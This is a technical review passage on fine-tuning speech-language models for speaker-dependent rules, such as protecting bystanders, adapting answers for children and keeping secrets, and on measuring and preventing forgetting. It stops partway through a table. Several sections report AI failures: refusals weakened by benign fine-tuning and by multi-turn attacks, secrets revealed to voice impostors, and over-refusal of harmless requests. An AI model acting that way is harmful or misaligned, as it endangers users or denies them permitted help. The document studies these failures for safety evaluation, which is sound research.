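Every question appears twice, once with a general instruction and once with an instruction limited to the main speaker. For a bystander question, this makes a contrastive pair in which only the instruction differs, so the model can't succeed by always refusing or by failing to hear the bystander. The training changed only rank-32 LoRA matrices in the backbone.

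The benchmark measures accuracy for both speakers under each instruction, in a general mode and a selective one where "I don't know" is the right answer about the bystander. Selective Efficacy is the harmonic mean of the four accuracies:

$$\text{Selective Efficacy} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{M_g} + \dfrac{1}{M_s} + \dfrac{1}{B_g} + \dfrac{1}{B_s}}$$

M and B stand for the main speaker and the bystander, and g and s for the two modes. Selective Efficacy is a harmonic mean, so low scores reduce it more than they reduce an ordinary average. The original Qwen2.5-Omni has an ordinary average of 71.8% but a Selective Efficacy of 63.9%, because it did poorly on bystander questions in both modes.

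| Model | Main speaker, general | Main speaker, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | Selective Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 96.0 | 95.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, trained | 93.3 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, original | 94.2 | 93.7 | 54.7 | 31.5 | 56.1 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, trained | 97.4 | 94.3 | 81.0 | 96.1 | 91.7 |

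Both models became much better at protecting bystanders, and also at understanding them when allowed to. In general mode, the same training lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the main speaker by 2.7 points but raised the accuracy of Step-Audio-2-mini, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, by 3.2. Both changes are larger than sampling error would explain with 1,000 questions about the main speaker.

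Qwen2.5-Omni's loss looks more like over-refusal than forgetting. When Zhan and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option, the trained model scored 97.6% on the main speaker in general mode, compared with 97.2% for the original. So it could still understand the main speaker but sometimes chose "I don't know" when that was available. On open-ended questions in selective mode, it refused none about the main speaker and 92% of those about the bystander. Step-Audio-2-mini's gain also depends on the format, since without the "I don't know" option its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.2% after training.

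Results also differed between real and synthetic recordings, which the averages obscure. In selective mode, Qwen2.5-Omni's main-speaker accuracy fell by 4.8 points on conversations that volunteers had recorded, but by 0.8 points on synthetic mixtures like those in the training data. Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy fell by 2.4 points on the real recordings and rose by 3.6 on the synthetic ones. Only Qwen2.5-Omni's loss on real recordings is convincing.

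None of these scores measures forgetting in the strict sense, because the training included questions about the main speaker. Zhan and colleagues report no general voice-chat test in the paper or its appendix, so it is unclear whether the models became worse at following instructions, transcribing speech or holding an ordinary conversation. Since only the backbone changed, even a test with typed questions would help show whether they did.

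Another kind of bystander training teaches an assistant when to stay silent. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni to carry out a command from the person wearing the device but ignore the same words from a bystander. They used contrastive pairs of recordings and examples of ordinary answers, tool use and translation. On 80 held-out pairs, the trained model ignored 91.3% of bystander commands, up from 0%. It also chose the right tool for every command the wearer gave nearby, up from 81.3%, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore every command.

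In these pairs, the bystander also sounds farther away and speaks after a pause. When the wearer's own commands were made to sound distant, the trained model ignored 60% of them. Zhang and colleagues count this as correct because their rule requires the wearer to be close. It would be a serious problem for a device meant to work across a room.

### Safety rules tested with VoiceBench

Two studies from 2026 trained models to adapt their answers to the speaker or the surroundings and also reported VoiceBench scores. The first, *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, Monash, 2026), taught Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio to take account of a speaker's age, gender and emotion. For example, a child who asks how to fix a broken lamp should be told to find an adult. The training data again consisted of contrastive pairs, with each of 4,500 questions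 spoken in two contrasting ways. In a separate test with 70 risky questions in children's voices, the share of suitable answers rose from 7% to 97% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4% to 99% for Kimi-Audio.

VoiceBench scores fell slightly. Applying LoRA to all 28 layers of the backbone lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's overall score from 73.42 to 71.16 and Kimi-Audio's from 76.91 to 75.77. The team's preferred method, which trains only the first 15 layers and adds a temporary classifier that has to identify the speaker's traits, gave scores of 72.34 and 76.06. All four scores are below the originals, but only Qwen2.5-Omni's 2.3-point drop with 28-layer LoRA exceeds the earlier threshold of about 1.7 points for separate samples, so only that drop is convincing by itself.

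Kimi-Audio's starting score here matches the average of Moonshot's own results and is higher than the score Wang and colleagues measured for VoxPrivacy. If the Monash team took the baseline from published results instead of running the test, differences in testing could explain part of the apparent loss.

The training doesn't seem to have made the models treat many adults as children. An answer scores 1 if it suits the speaker, −1 if it suits the wrong kind of speaker, and 0 if it is general. With the preferred method, 97.3% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on age were suitable and the mean score was 0.945, so only about 2.8% (0.973 − 0.945) suited the wrong age group.

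The second study, *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), made a version of Qwen3-Omni more cautious when a child is speaking or can be heard nearby. The model often did this when instructed to pay attention to the voice and background, but rarely without the instruction. *ParaBridge* therefore let the model answer without the instruction, and trained each next-token prediction to match what the same model would predict with it. After training on 1,000 recordings, the share of answers that responded properly to such cues rose from 14.6% to 40.3%, averaged over six kinds of safety test.

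They report that the VoiceBench average barely changed, from 68.98 to 68.63. The individual subsets changed more.

| Subset | Original | Trained | Change, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (1 to 5) | 4.92 | 4.89 | −0.6 |
| CommonEval (1 to 5) | 4.92 | 4.64 | −5.6 |
| WildVoice (1 to 5) | 4.79 | 4.65 | −2.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.04 | 60.73 | −4.3 |
| MMSU | 53.06 | 55.20 | +2.1 |
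| BBH | 88.83 | 89.96 | +1.1 |

The published averages include only the last three rows. Across all six subsets, the average falls from 83.3 before training to 81.6 afterwards, a loss of 1.7 points instead of 0.35. CommonEval's drop is larger than the 3.9 points needed to distinguish it from sampling error. The drop on OpenBookQA would be convincing in a paired comparison if fewer than about 22% of the answers changed between right and wrong, in either direction.

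The OpenBookQA scores are also oddly low for this model, since the older Kimi-Audio gets about 84%. VoiceBench searches each response for the right letter and may have missed some correct answers, in which case the drop could partly reflect a change in format. The results don't include IFEval or AdvBench, so they can't show whether the model became worse at following instructions about the form of its answers or at refusing openly harmful requests.

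Wang and colleagues checked for unnecessary caution by taking risky requests and removing the reason for concern, for instance by replacing the child's voice with an adult's. The trained model gave a needless warning or refusal 3.4% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the original model when given the extra instruction. The researchers don't report the original model's rate without the instruction, which is the baseline needed to measure how much over-refusal the training added.

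## What else can lower a voice-chat score, and what losses can the score miss?

A speech-language model that scores badly after policy training may have scored almost as badly before, because speech adaptation had already damaged its underlying text model. It may also have misheard the questions, or answered in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Conversely, a model can keep its VoiceBench score while its spoken replies become hard to understand, or keep most of it while its refusals weaken.

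### Losses from speech adaptation

A wrong answer to a spoken question doesn't show whether the model misheard the question or ignored the instructions. Speech-IFEval, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, avoids this problem by scoring only whether the model follows the parts of an instruction that don't depend on the recording. For example, a written instruction might tell the model to transcribe a clip in all capitals. A program checks only for the capitals, not the accuracy of the transcript, so a model that mishears the clip can still get full marks.

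The benchmark has three groups of tasks. In the first, the model answers closed questions about a recording and must follow a format rule, such as using capitals or quotation marks. In the second, it responds to creative requests and must use bullet points, include a particular word or reach a minimum length. In the third, it must reason step by step, and GPT-4o judges whether it did. The instruction-following rate (IF) is the average over the three groups.

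For comparison, Lu and colleagues gave the original text models the same instructions with a written description of each recording. It contained a transcript and the speaker's gender and emotion, all produced by separate recognisers. The forgetting rate is the relative difference between the two models:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{IF}_{\text{speech}} - \mathrm{IF}_{\text{text}}}{\mathrm{IF}_{\text{text}}}$$

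A negative value is a loss. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Speech-language model | Original text model | IF, text model | IF, speech model | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | Vicuna 7B | 64.73 | 29.19 | −54.90 |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B | 74.07 | 36.89 | −50.20 |
| BLSP-emo | Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.34 | 60.20 | −17.92 |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 92.53 | 76.13 | −17.73 |
| DeSTA2 | Llama 3 8B | 92.53 | 89.23 | −3.57 |

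LTU-AS and SALMONN lost at least half of their instruction-following ability, even though both used LoRA. Their developers trained them on examples of specific speech tasks, often with rigid answers. The other three models learned from answers that their own text models generated.

Lu and colleagues also tried weakening SALMONN's LoRA addition without further training, as Tang and colleagues had done. Reducing the scaling constant from 32 to 4 raised the model's instruction-following rate from 36.89% to 68.06%. But its word error rate rose from 2.64% to 11.07%, and its accuracy at recognising speakers' gender fell from 72.5% to 1.5%.

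A format rule can also change answers it shouldn't affect. Qwen2-Audio identified the speaker's emotion correctly 67.5% of the time with the original instructions, but only 39.5% of the time on the same recordings when a format rule was added. A low emotion-recognition score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't detect emotion in speech.

The forgetting rate may measure more than lost text ability, because the speech model received a recording and the text model a written description. A model could follow typed instructions well but fail to follow them when the conversation includes audio. Testing both models on text alone removes this difference.

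Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Is Text All You Need?*. They connected a frozen Whisper encoder to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained the connecting layer along with the attention weights in 24 of the backbone's 28 layers. The training data covered transcription, emotion recognition and spoken reasoning questions. They then gave typed tests to the original and adapted backbones under the same settings.

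| Typed test | Before, % | After, % | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, individual instructions followed | 79.62 | 68.71 | −10.91 |
| IFEval, requests with every instruction followed | 71.35 | 59.33 | −12.01 |
| MMLU, knowledge of many subjects | 73.35 | 69.14 | −4.22 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation | 64.30 | 66.56 | +2.26 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 69.45 | 69.52 | +0.08 |

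The IFEval losses are much too large to be sampling error on 541 requests, but they come from a single training run. The steady GSM8K score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data included spoken GSM8K questions. Under stricter scoring that accepts only GSM8K's own answer format, the score rose from 8% to 69%, so the model had clearly learned from those examples. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the instruction-following loss.

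### Forgetting text or failing to connect speech to it

A model can know an answer when someone types the question and fail to give it when someone says the same words. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, call this failure misalignment and measure it separately from forgetting. Let Q be the original text model, P the speech-adapted model, w a written passage, and c the same passage with parts of it spoken. Then forgetting F and misalignment M are

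$$F = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid w)\big), \qquad M = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Each sum runs over the next-token predictions for a large set of passages. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose only two next words are possible, and the original model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% while the adapted model gives them 60% and 40%. That prediction adds about 0.23 to F.

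Cuervo and colleagues trained many versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on speech, varying the training objective and the amount of data, and tested each on six sets of questions. Misalignment, meaning that a model treats speech differently from text, accounted on its own for 75% of the variation in accuracy on spoken questions, and forgetting on its own for about 46%. These shares overlap, but forgetting explained only about 5% of the variation that misalignment left unexplained, while misalignment explained 56% of the variation that forgetting left unexplained. This is a correlation within one small family of models, but it suggests that misalignment caused most of their trouble with spoken questions.

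Released models differ in how much of their loss also appears on typed questions. On average over the six sets, Qwen2-Audio scored 2.2 points below its text model on typed questions and 17.8 below on spoken ones. On OpenBookQA, it answered 73.4% of typed questions correctly but only 39.6% of spoken ones, so it failed on many spoken questions that it could answer when they were typed. GLM-4-Voice, another open model, was 13.6 points below its text model on typed questions and 20.1 below on spoken ones, so about two thirds of its loss was already present in text. A test with only spoken questions would show a similar loss in both models and wouldn't reveal the different causes.

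### Comparing typed, clean and noisy questions

The same idea can help to locate damage from policy training. A developer would run one set of questions as text, as clean speech and as noisy speech, before and after training. Call the three scores T, C and N, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The loss on noisy speech then splits exactly into three parts:

$$N_0 - N_1 = \underbrace{(T_0 - T_1)}_{\text{typed loss}} + \underbrace{\big[(T_1 - C_1) - (T_0 - C_0)\big]}_{\text{wider gap between text and speech}} + \underbrace{\big[(C_1 - N_1) - (C_0 - N_0)\big]}_{\text{more harm from noise}}$$

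Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model's score falls from 80 to 77 on typed questions, from 72 to 61 on clean speech, and from 65 to 52 on noisy speech. Of the 13 points lost on noisy speech, 3 come from the drop in text ability, 8 from a wider gap between text and clean speech, and 2 from greater sensitivity to noise. Most of the loss is specific to speech, so a remedy that protects only text ability would not prevent it.

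| Typed | Clean speech | Noisy speech | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls equally | Falls equally | The backbone lost an ability, or began refusing or answering in a different style | Read the answers |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | The encoder or adaptor changed, or the backbone uses speech vectors less well | Have the model transcribe the questions |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | The model copes less well with noise, probably because of its encoder | Try other noises and accents |
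| Falls | Steady | Steady | Text ability fell while the new data gave practice with speech | Test spoken tasks that weren't in the data |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | No loss on these questions, or scores too close to the floor or ceiling | Use harder or easier questions |

Knowing which weights the developer trained helps narrow down why a score changed. VoxPrivacy trained only the encoder and adaptor, so any change in the model's score on typed prompts would have to come from the testing, for instance from randomness in generation or an inconsistent judge.

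The changes in the gaps are less certain than the individual scores, because each change is calculated from four scores that each have sampling error. Comparing the results question by question also helps reduce this uncertainty.

The published experiments on secrets, refusals and bystanders don't report all six scores. VoxSafeBench, by Wang and colleagues, is the closest template for such a test. It presents the same sensitive requests as text, clean speech, and speech with varied voices and background sounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro disclosed credentials such as account numbers in 23.9% of typed requests, 77.7% of clean spoken ones and 81.2% of varied ones. Nearly all of the increase came from the switch to speech. Kimi-Audio's rates were 66.8%, 62.9% and 65.2%, so its disclosures had little to do with speech. These figures compare forms of input at one point in time, so they don't show the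 effect of any round of training.

Another useful control is to replace the recording with silence. Hsu and colleagues tested their model on VoiceBench's BBH puzzles with the question written in the prompt as well as spoken. It got 57.9% right with the spoken question and about 55% when noise or silence replaced it. Always giving the most common answer for each type of puzzle would have scored 53.7%. A score from this setup is almost no evidence of hearing, because a model whose encoder had stopped working would lose only about 3 points.

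### The sound of the reply

VoiceBench focuses on text and leaves out the speech that users hear. In *SOVA-Bench*, Hou, Liu and colleagues transcribed models' spoken replies and counted how many words differed from the models' own written replies. The error rate was 4.7% for LLaMA-Omni and 25.9% for the much smaller Mini-Omni2, mainly because Mini-Omni2 often stopped speaking too early. Yet Mini-Omni2 had the highest rating for sound quality, so a test of how natural a voice sounds can miss an error rate this high.

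Larger models also have this problem. *S³-Bench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored written answers and spoken replies separately on 1,980 spoken science questions, mostly at college level.

| Model | Correct written answers, % | Word error rate of spoken reply, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 53.18 | 50.24 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.44 | 20.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.53 | 4.31 |

Of these three, the model with the best written answers was the hardest to understand. Some of the errors come from formulas and formatting that a model can write but can't read aloud, so everyday conversation should produce fewer of them. The speech recogniser that transcribed the replies also makes mistakes.

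Policy training could plausibly damage a model's speech without changing its text. Kimi-Audio's text and audio branches share their lower layers, so training those layers on written answers alone changes the audio branch's inputs without correcting its output. To detect this, a developer would have to compare transcripts of spoken replies from before and after training.

### Long conversations

VoiceBench's eight subsets treat each request separately, so they can't show whether a model forgets a correction the user made five turns earlier. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes spoken conversations of up to seven turns among its 10,497 examples, and grades each reply on its content, its sound quality, and how well the speech matches the text. S³-Bench contains 213 science dialogues with simulated users, who range from beginners to experts and may be anxious or overconfident.

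Refusals can also weaken during a conversation. In VoxSafeBench, open models refused more than 91% of plainly harmful requests, but when attackers built up to the request over several typed turns, most models refused fewer than 15%. A model could therefore keep a perfect score on AdvBench, which uses single requests, while becoming more likely to comply with multi-turn attacks.

### Rules that depend on who is speaking

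A model that treats every voice alike can get full marks on VoiceBench. The main part of VoxSafeBench instead uses requests that are harmless in writing but need a different response because of the voice or the surroundings. For example, when asked how to use a power drill, a model should give an adult instructions but tell a child to find an adult. The researchers remind each model that the voice and surroundings may matter, without saying what to listen for.

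Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 90% of the children's voices when asked directly, but only 0.5% of its answers to the children's requests took their age into account. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 83.1% and 39.5%. When Wang and colleagues wrote in the request that the speaker was a child, 85.0% of Gemini's answers were suitable. So Gemini could usually recognise a child's voice and usually give a suitable answer when told the speaker was a child, but it often failed to adjust its answer based on the voice alone.

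By contrast, telling Gemini in writing that the speaker was angry raised its rate of suitable answers only from 16.3% to 32.0%. It apparently hadn't learned to calm an angry person before explaining how to use a dangerous tool. Kimi-Audio had a more basic problem, as it identified only 1.3% of children's voices.

The same checks would be useful after training on secrets. If an assistant starts telling strangers what its owner confided, it may no longer be able to distinguish the voices, or it may distinguish them but no longer apply the privacy rule. Asking it whether two voices match, and then labelling the speakers in writing, would help show which failure occurred. VoxSafeBench includes the 586 human recordings from VoxPrivacy, on which most open models were right about half the time. Gemini 3 Pro reached 77.2% in English but revealed secrets to about 36% of impostors.

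Scoring has to distinguish suitable answers from useless ones. Kimi-Audio directly answered only 17.5% of the dangerous-tool questions from angry speakers, but only 1.3% of its answers acknowledged the anger, and the others were broken, off-topic or generic. A fine-tuned model that had forgotten how to hold a conversation could also look safe because it rarely answered directly.

The table compares VoiceBench with three newer benchmarks.

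| Benchmark | Size | Sound of the reply | Conversation | Rules that depend on the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench | 6,783 requests | Not scored | Single requests | None |
| VoiceAssistant-Eval | 10,497 examples | Quality and match with the text | Up to seven turns | None about who may know what, though some tasks involve imitating a voice |
| S³-Bench | 1,980 questions and 213 dialogues | Match with the text, including technical terms | Multi-turn dialogues with simulated users | None, though answers should suit the user's expertise |
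| VoxSafeBench | 26,372 items | Not scored | Multi-turn attacks and dialogues about secrets | Children, impaired speakers, bystanders, and owners of secrets |

For secret-keeping, VoxSafeBench is the most relevant addition to VoiceBench, but the spoken replies would need a further test. VoiceAssistant-Eval and S³-Bench could show that an assistant had begun to mumble, but not that it had begun to mix up its users.

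### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can change how a model handles harmful requests. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained Kimi-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3 on ordinary spoken questions and answers, using LoRA on the backbone and freezing the encoder. All three models became more willing to answer harmful spoken requests. In the badly affected versions that the team also tested for general ability, the attack success rate rose from below 8% to between 24% and 66%. Other runs on harmless data did less damage, and a few made the models slightly safer.

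General ability changed much less. Accuracy on VoiceBench's BBH puzzles fell by 5.3 points for Kimi-Audio and 4.0 for Audio Flamingo 3, and rose by 0.7 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The contrast is clearest for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 30.1%, so a developer who relied on BBH would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Audio Flamingo 3 started at 52.5%, barely above chance, so its score had almost no room to fall on this test. Kimi-Audio's drop is large enough to be convincing and came mostly from one of the four puzzle types, where its score fell by 16.4 points. Roh and colleagues call the changes in general ability slight, which is fair compared with the safety losses but understates Kimi-Audio's drop.

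Training had suppressed the models' refusals, as it had SALMONN's instruction-following, but the models could still refuse. When the team added a written instruction to decline harmful requests, attack success on the same test fell below 1% for all three. Refusal should be easier to restore because the models can still do it, but users of an assistant without such an instruction would still be exposed.

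VoiceBench can detect this kind of loss if the developer runs AdvBench and checks that score separately, because the overall average gives AdvBench too little weight.

The average can hide such a loss completely when the training data includes test questions. Roh and colleagues' training data included VoiceBench's SD-QA collection, which has 6,083 recordings across all its accents. They measured general ability on BBH instead, which avoids the overlap. But another developer could train on the same recordings, gain 24 points on SD-QA by learning the answers, and raise the overall average by 3 points, enough to cancel a 24-point loss on AdvBench. The averages from before and after training should therefore both exclude any subset whose questions appear in the training data.

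## How well does mixing in other training data prevent forgetting?

Replay, which mixes examples of older or more general tasks into the new training data, worked best among the remedies that researchers have compared on a speech-language model. It recovered almost nine tenths of the accuracy the model had lost on typed questions, but only two thirds of what it had lost in following instructions. However, the model was being trained to listen and speak rather than to follow a policy, so the main evidence for policy behaviours is still VoxPrivacy's training mixture, which included roughly 30% general data.

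### The replay loss

The ordinary fine-tuning loss covers only the new examples. Replay adds a term for the old ones:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

L_new and L_old are the average losses per token on the new and the replayed examples, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. Shuffling the two kinds of data together also sets λ, perhaps without the developer noticing. If a share ρ of the answer tokens comes from old tasks, λ is ρ/(1 − ρ), so a 30% share gives 0.43. VoxPrivacy's 30% is a share of hours, and its transcripts contain so many words that the effective λ was probably closer to 1.

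Raising λ protects old abilities, but it can weaken the new behaviour if the model lacks the capacity for both. In the earlier two-weight model of an assistant that learns to withhold an appointment from strangers, adding the owner's example with any positive λ leads training to (0, 1), where both losses are zero. Without the second weight, the model can't distinguish between voices, so it gives everyone the same output w. The total loss ½w² + ½λ(1 − w)² is then lowest at w = λ/(1 + λ). This output is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.9 when λ = 9, at which point both the owner and the stranger get an answer.

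### Replay against merging and weaker LoRA

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared three remedies for forgetting while turning an 11-billion-parameter Llama model into a speech-language model (*Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*). Their model converts sound into discrete tokens, and its vocabulary includes 10,000 kinds of these alongside the text tokens.

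The model first learned to transcribe the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. It then learned to read the same transcripts aloud, alternating between text and speech tokens word by word. Finally, it learned to answer spoken questions by transcribing the question, writing an answer and speaking it. The team used LoRA on the attention layers, but trained the embeddings, the output layer and the last five attention layers in full.

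With replay, each stage also included random examples from every earlier stage, plus typed instructions and answers that stood in for Llama's original training data. Each set added 0.5% to the current stage's data, so the last stage contained about 1.5% replay.

The second remedy, merging, averages the weights of models saved at different stages. In the simplest version, the final model made up 90% of the average and the original model 2%. Two variants, TIES and DARE, also discard some of the weight changes. The third remedy weakens the LoRA addition after training by lowering the constant α, here from 16 to 15 or 14.

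The question columns below show averages over three sets (Llama Questions, Web Questions and a trivia set), and the IFEval column shows the share of typed requests for which the model followed every instruction. All figures are percentages.

| Remedy | Typed questions | Spoken questions, written answers | Spoken questions, spoken answers | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.1 | – | – | 67.1 |
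| None | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Merging, simple average | 10.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| Merging, TIES | 7.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Merging, DARE | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 11.8 |
| LoRA constant 15 | 8.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| LoRA constant 14 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Replay | 62.6 | 33.2 | 16.3 | 47.5 |
| Replay and simple average | 64.4 | 26.7 | 8.5 | 50.3 |
| Replay and TIES | 63.2 | 25.2 | 8.2 | 50.1 |
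| Replay and DARE | 62.1 | 24.2 | 7.5 | 43.8 |
| Replay and LoRA constant 15 | 63.9 | 34.3 | 16.0 | 43.7 |
| Replay and LoRA constant 14 | 63.5 | 34.5 | 15.6 | 49.0 |

Without a remedy, the model lost nearly all of its text ability, most of it while learning to speak. A little replay prevented most of that loss, though the model's IFEval score stayed almost 20 points below the original. Replay also made the model much better at the new task, because it has to write an answer before it can speak one, and losing its text knowledge had ruined its spoken answers too. A rule about secrets doesn't depend on old abilities in this way, so replay may help the model less in learning it, or may interfere.

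Merging and scaling alone did almost nothing, but Hsiao and colleagues tried only mild versions. Their merged models gave the damaged final model 90% of the weight, and their α of 14 kept 88% of the LoRA addition. By contrast, the Speech-IFEval team had cut SALMONN's LoRA scaling constant from 32 to 4 to restore its instruction-following. Lowering α also can't undo changes to fully trained layers. The comparison therefore shows only that replay beats these settings. When combined with replay, scaling made little difference, while merging roughly halved accuracy on spoken answers.

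### When the original data isn't available

A developer who adds a policy behaviour often starts from another company's model and has no access to its training data. *Forgetting in Language Models*, a study of text models, tests using replay data generated by the original model instead. In its smallest experiment, a 2-million-parameter model learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Without replay, training on each new task destroyed the earlier skills. When the model first generated examples of its earlier tasks and was then trained on them alongside the new task, it forgot nothing.

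The study also compares two forms of the old loss. One is the usual next-token loss on the replayed text. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of disagreement introduced earlier, between the original model's predictions p₀ and the new model's p_θ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[\log p_0(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on θ, so the two losses push the weights in the same direction on average when the training text was written by the original model. The KL version is less noisy because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, instead of treating the one sampled token as correct.

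The choice of loss matters much more when the replay text comes from a source other than the model itself. The researchers taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and tested its science and general knowledge. To get replay data, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text such as the title of a clinical trial and the start of a Python program. The KL loss almost eliminated forgetting, both with this text and with another model's public training data. But the next-token loss on the other model's data caused more forgetting than using no replay data, perhaps because the model had two new kinds of text to learn.

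VoxPrivacy's general data also came from outside sources and helped a great deal, so outside data isn't always harmful, though much of this data came from the same corpora as the tests. For abilities that the replay data doesn't directly cover, the original model's own predictions look like the safer training target. A speech-language model would still need recordings to respond to, but the developer wouldn't need the original training answers, because they could play the model unlabelled speech and store its responses.

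Replay can't make up for a model's lack of capacity. According to *Forgetting in Language Models*, language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store at most 3 megabytes. The researchers trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens of text, or about 17,000 per parameter, and then on Spanish. Whatever value of λ they used, the model got worse on the original text as its Spanish improved. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. When they set λ high, the smaller or more heavily trained models never reached the target loss on Spanish, which is how the one-weight assistant failed with λ = 9.

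Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters, and nobody seems to have measured how much spare capacity a model like Kimi-Audio has. A rule about secrets contains far less information than a language, so capacity is less likely to limit policy training. A separate difficulty is that the model would need to represent the speaker's identity well enough to apply the rule.

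### Which examples to replay

Several studies of text models have examined how a model can keep its existing refusals while it learns something harmless, which is the reverse of the policy problem. Roh and colleagues found that speech models can lose their refusals during this kind of training.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. They sorted the candidate safety examples by behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or helping with a harmless one, and by type of harm. Refusals of harmful requests preserved safety best, especially when the selection covered every type of harm evenly. With 150 examples, this method gave a harmfulness score of 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.48 for random examples and 2.37 for none. With 1,000 examples,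 the scores were 0.53 for this method and 0.57 for random examples, so careful selection matters mainly when the developer can add only a few examples.

The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from only 0.05% extra data, but the matching result in its tables used 100 examples out of 20,000, or 0.5%. Over-refusal also rose with the number of safety examples, so the smallest adequate number is probably best.

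What the model learns from each replayed example may matter more than which examples the developer picks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two text models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. They added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task, and varied the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\, L_{\text{answers}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{scores}}$$

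L_answers is the next-token loss on supplied answers, which refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. L_scores is the squared difference between the new and original models' scores for every possible next token. Setting β and γ each to 0 or 1 gives four methods. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
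|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| New tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Original scores | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Matching the original scores kept each model's behaviour close to where it started. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless requests in this deliberately difficult set. Supplied answers made Mistral far safer than before, but it then refused two thirds of these harmless requests. Its scores on the three new tasks barely differed between methods, so testing only those tasks would not have revealed the refusals.

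By the definition used here, only matching the original scores purely remedies forgetting, because supplied answers also teach the model something new. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) also supports replay with stored scores. In its tests on three families of text model, this method preserved safety better than the other continual-learning methods tested, including merging and penalties on weight changes.

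For a speech policy, this suggests training on supplied answers for requests that the rule covers and on the original model's predictions for everything else. The contrastive pairs described earlier would be at the boundary between the two, where the original model's predictions may be wrong.

### Answers from the model itself

Training answers that differ in style from the model's own can cause forgetting even when their content is right. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this during speech adaptation by having the backbone write its own training answers. The backbone received a text description of each recording, such as a sad woman quietly asking "If not me, then who?", with a request such as "Describe the core of the clip with brevity." The model then learned to give the same answer when it received the recording instead of the description.

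Lu and colleagues produced 5 million training examples from 7,000 hours of audio. Their model followed instructions on Speech-IFEval slightly more often than its text reference, and scored 74.5 on nine VoiceBench subsets. That is strong retention, but they trained only the adaptor and froze the backbone, which protects text ability regardless of what the training answers look like.

To isolate the effect of the answers, the researchers trained on 500,000 examples with the same recordings and requests, changing only which model wrote the answers. Perplexity here is higher when the Llama backbone assigns the answers a lower probability. The speech tasks are 48 classification tasks, and the reasoning questions combine a sound with general knowledge.

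| Source of answers | Weights trained | Perplexity | Speech tasks, % | Reasoning, % | Speech-IFEval forgetting rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
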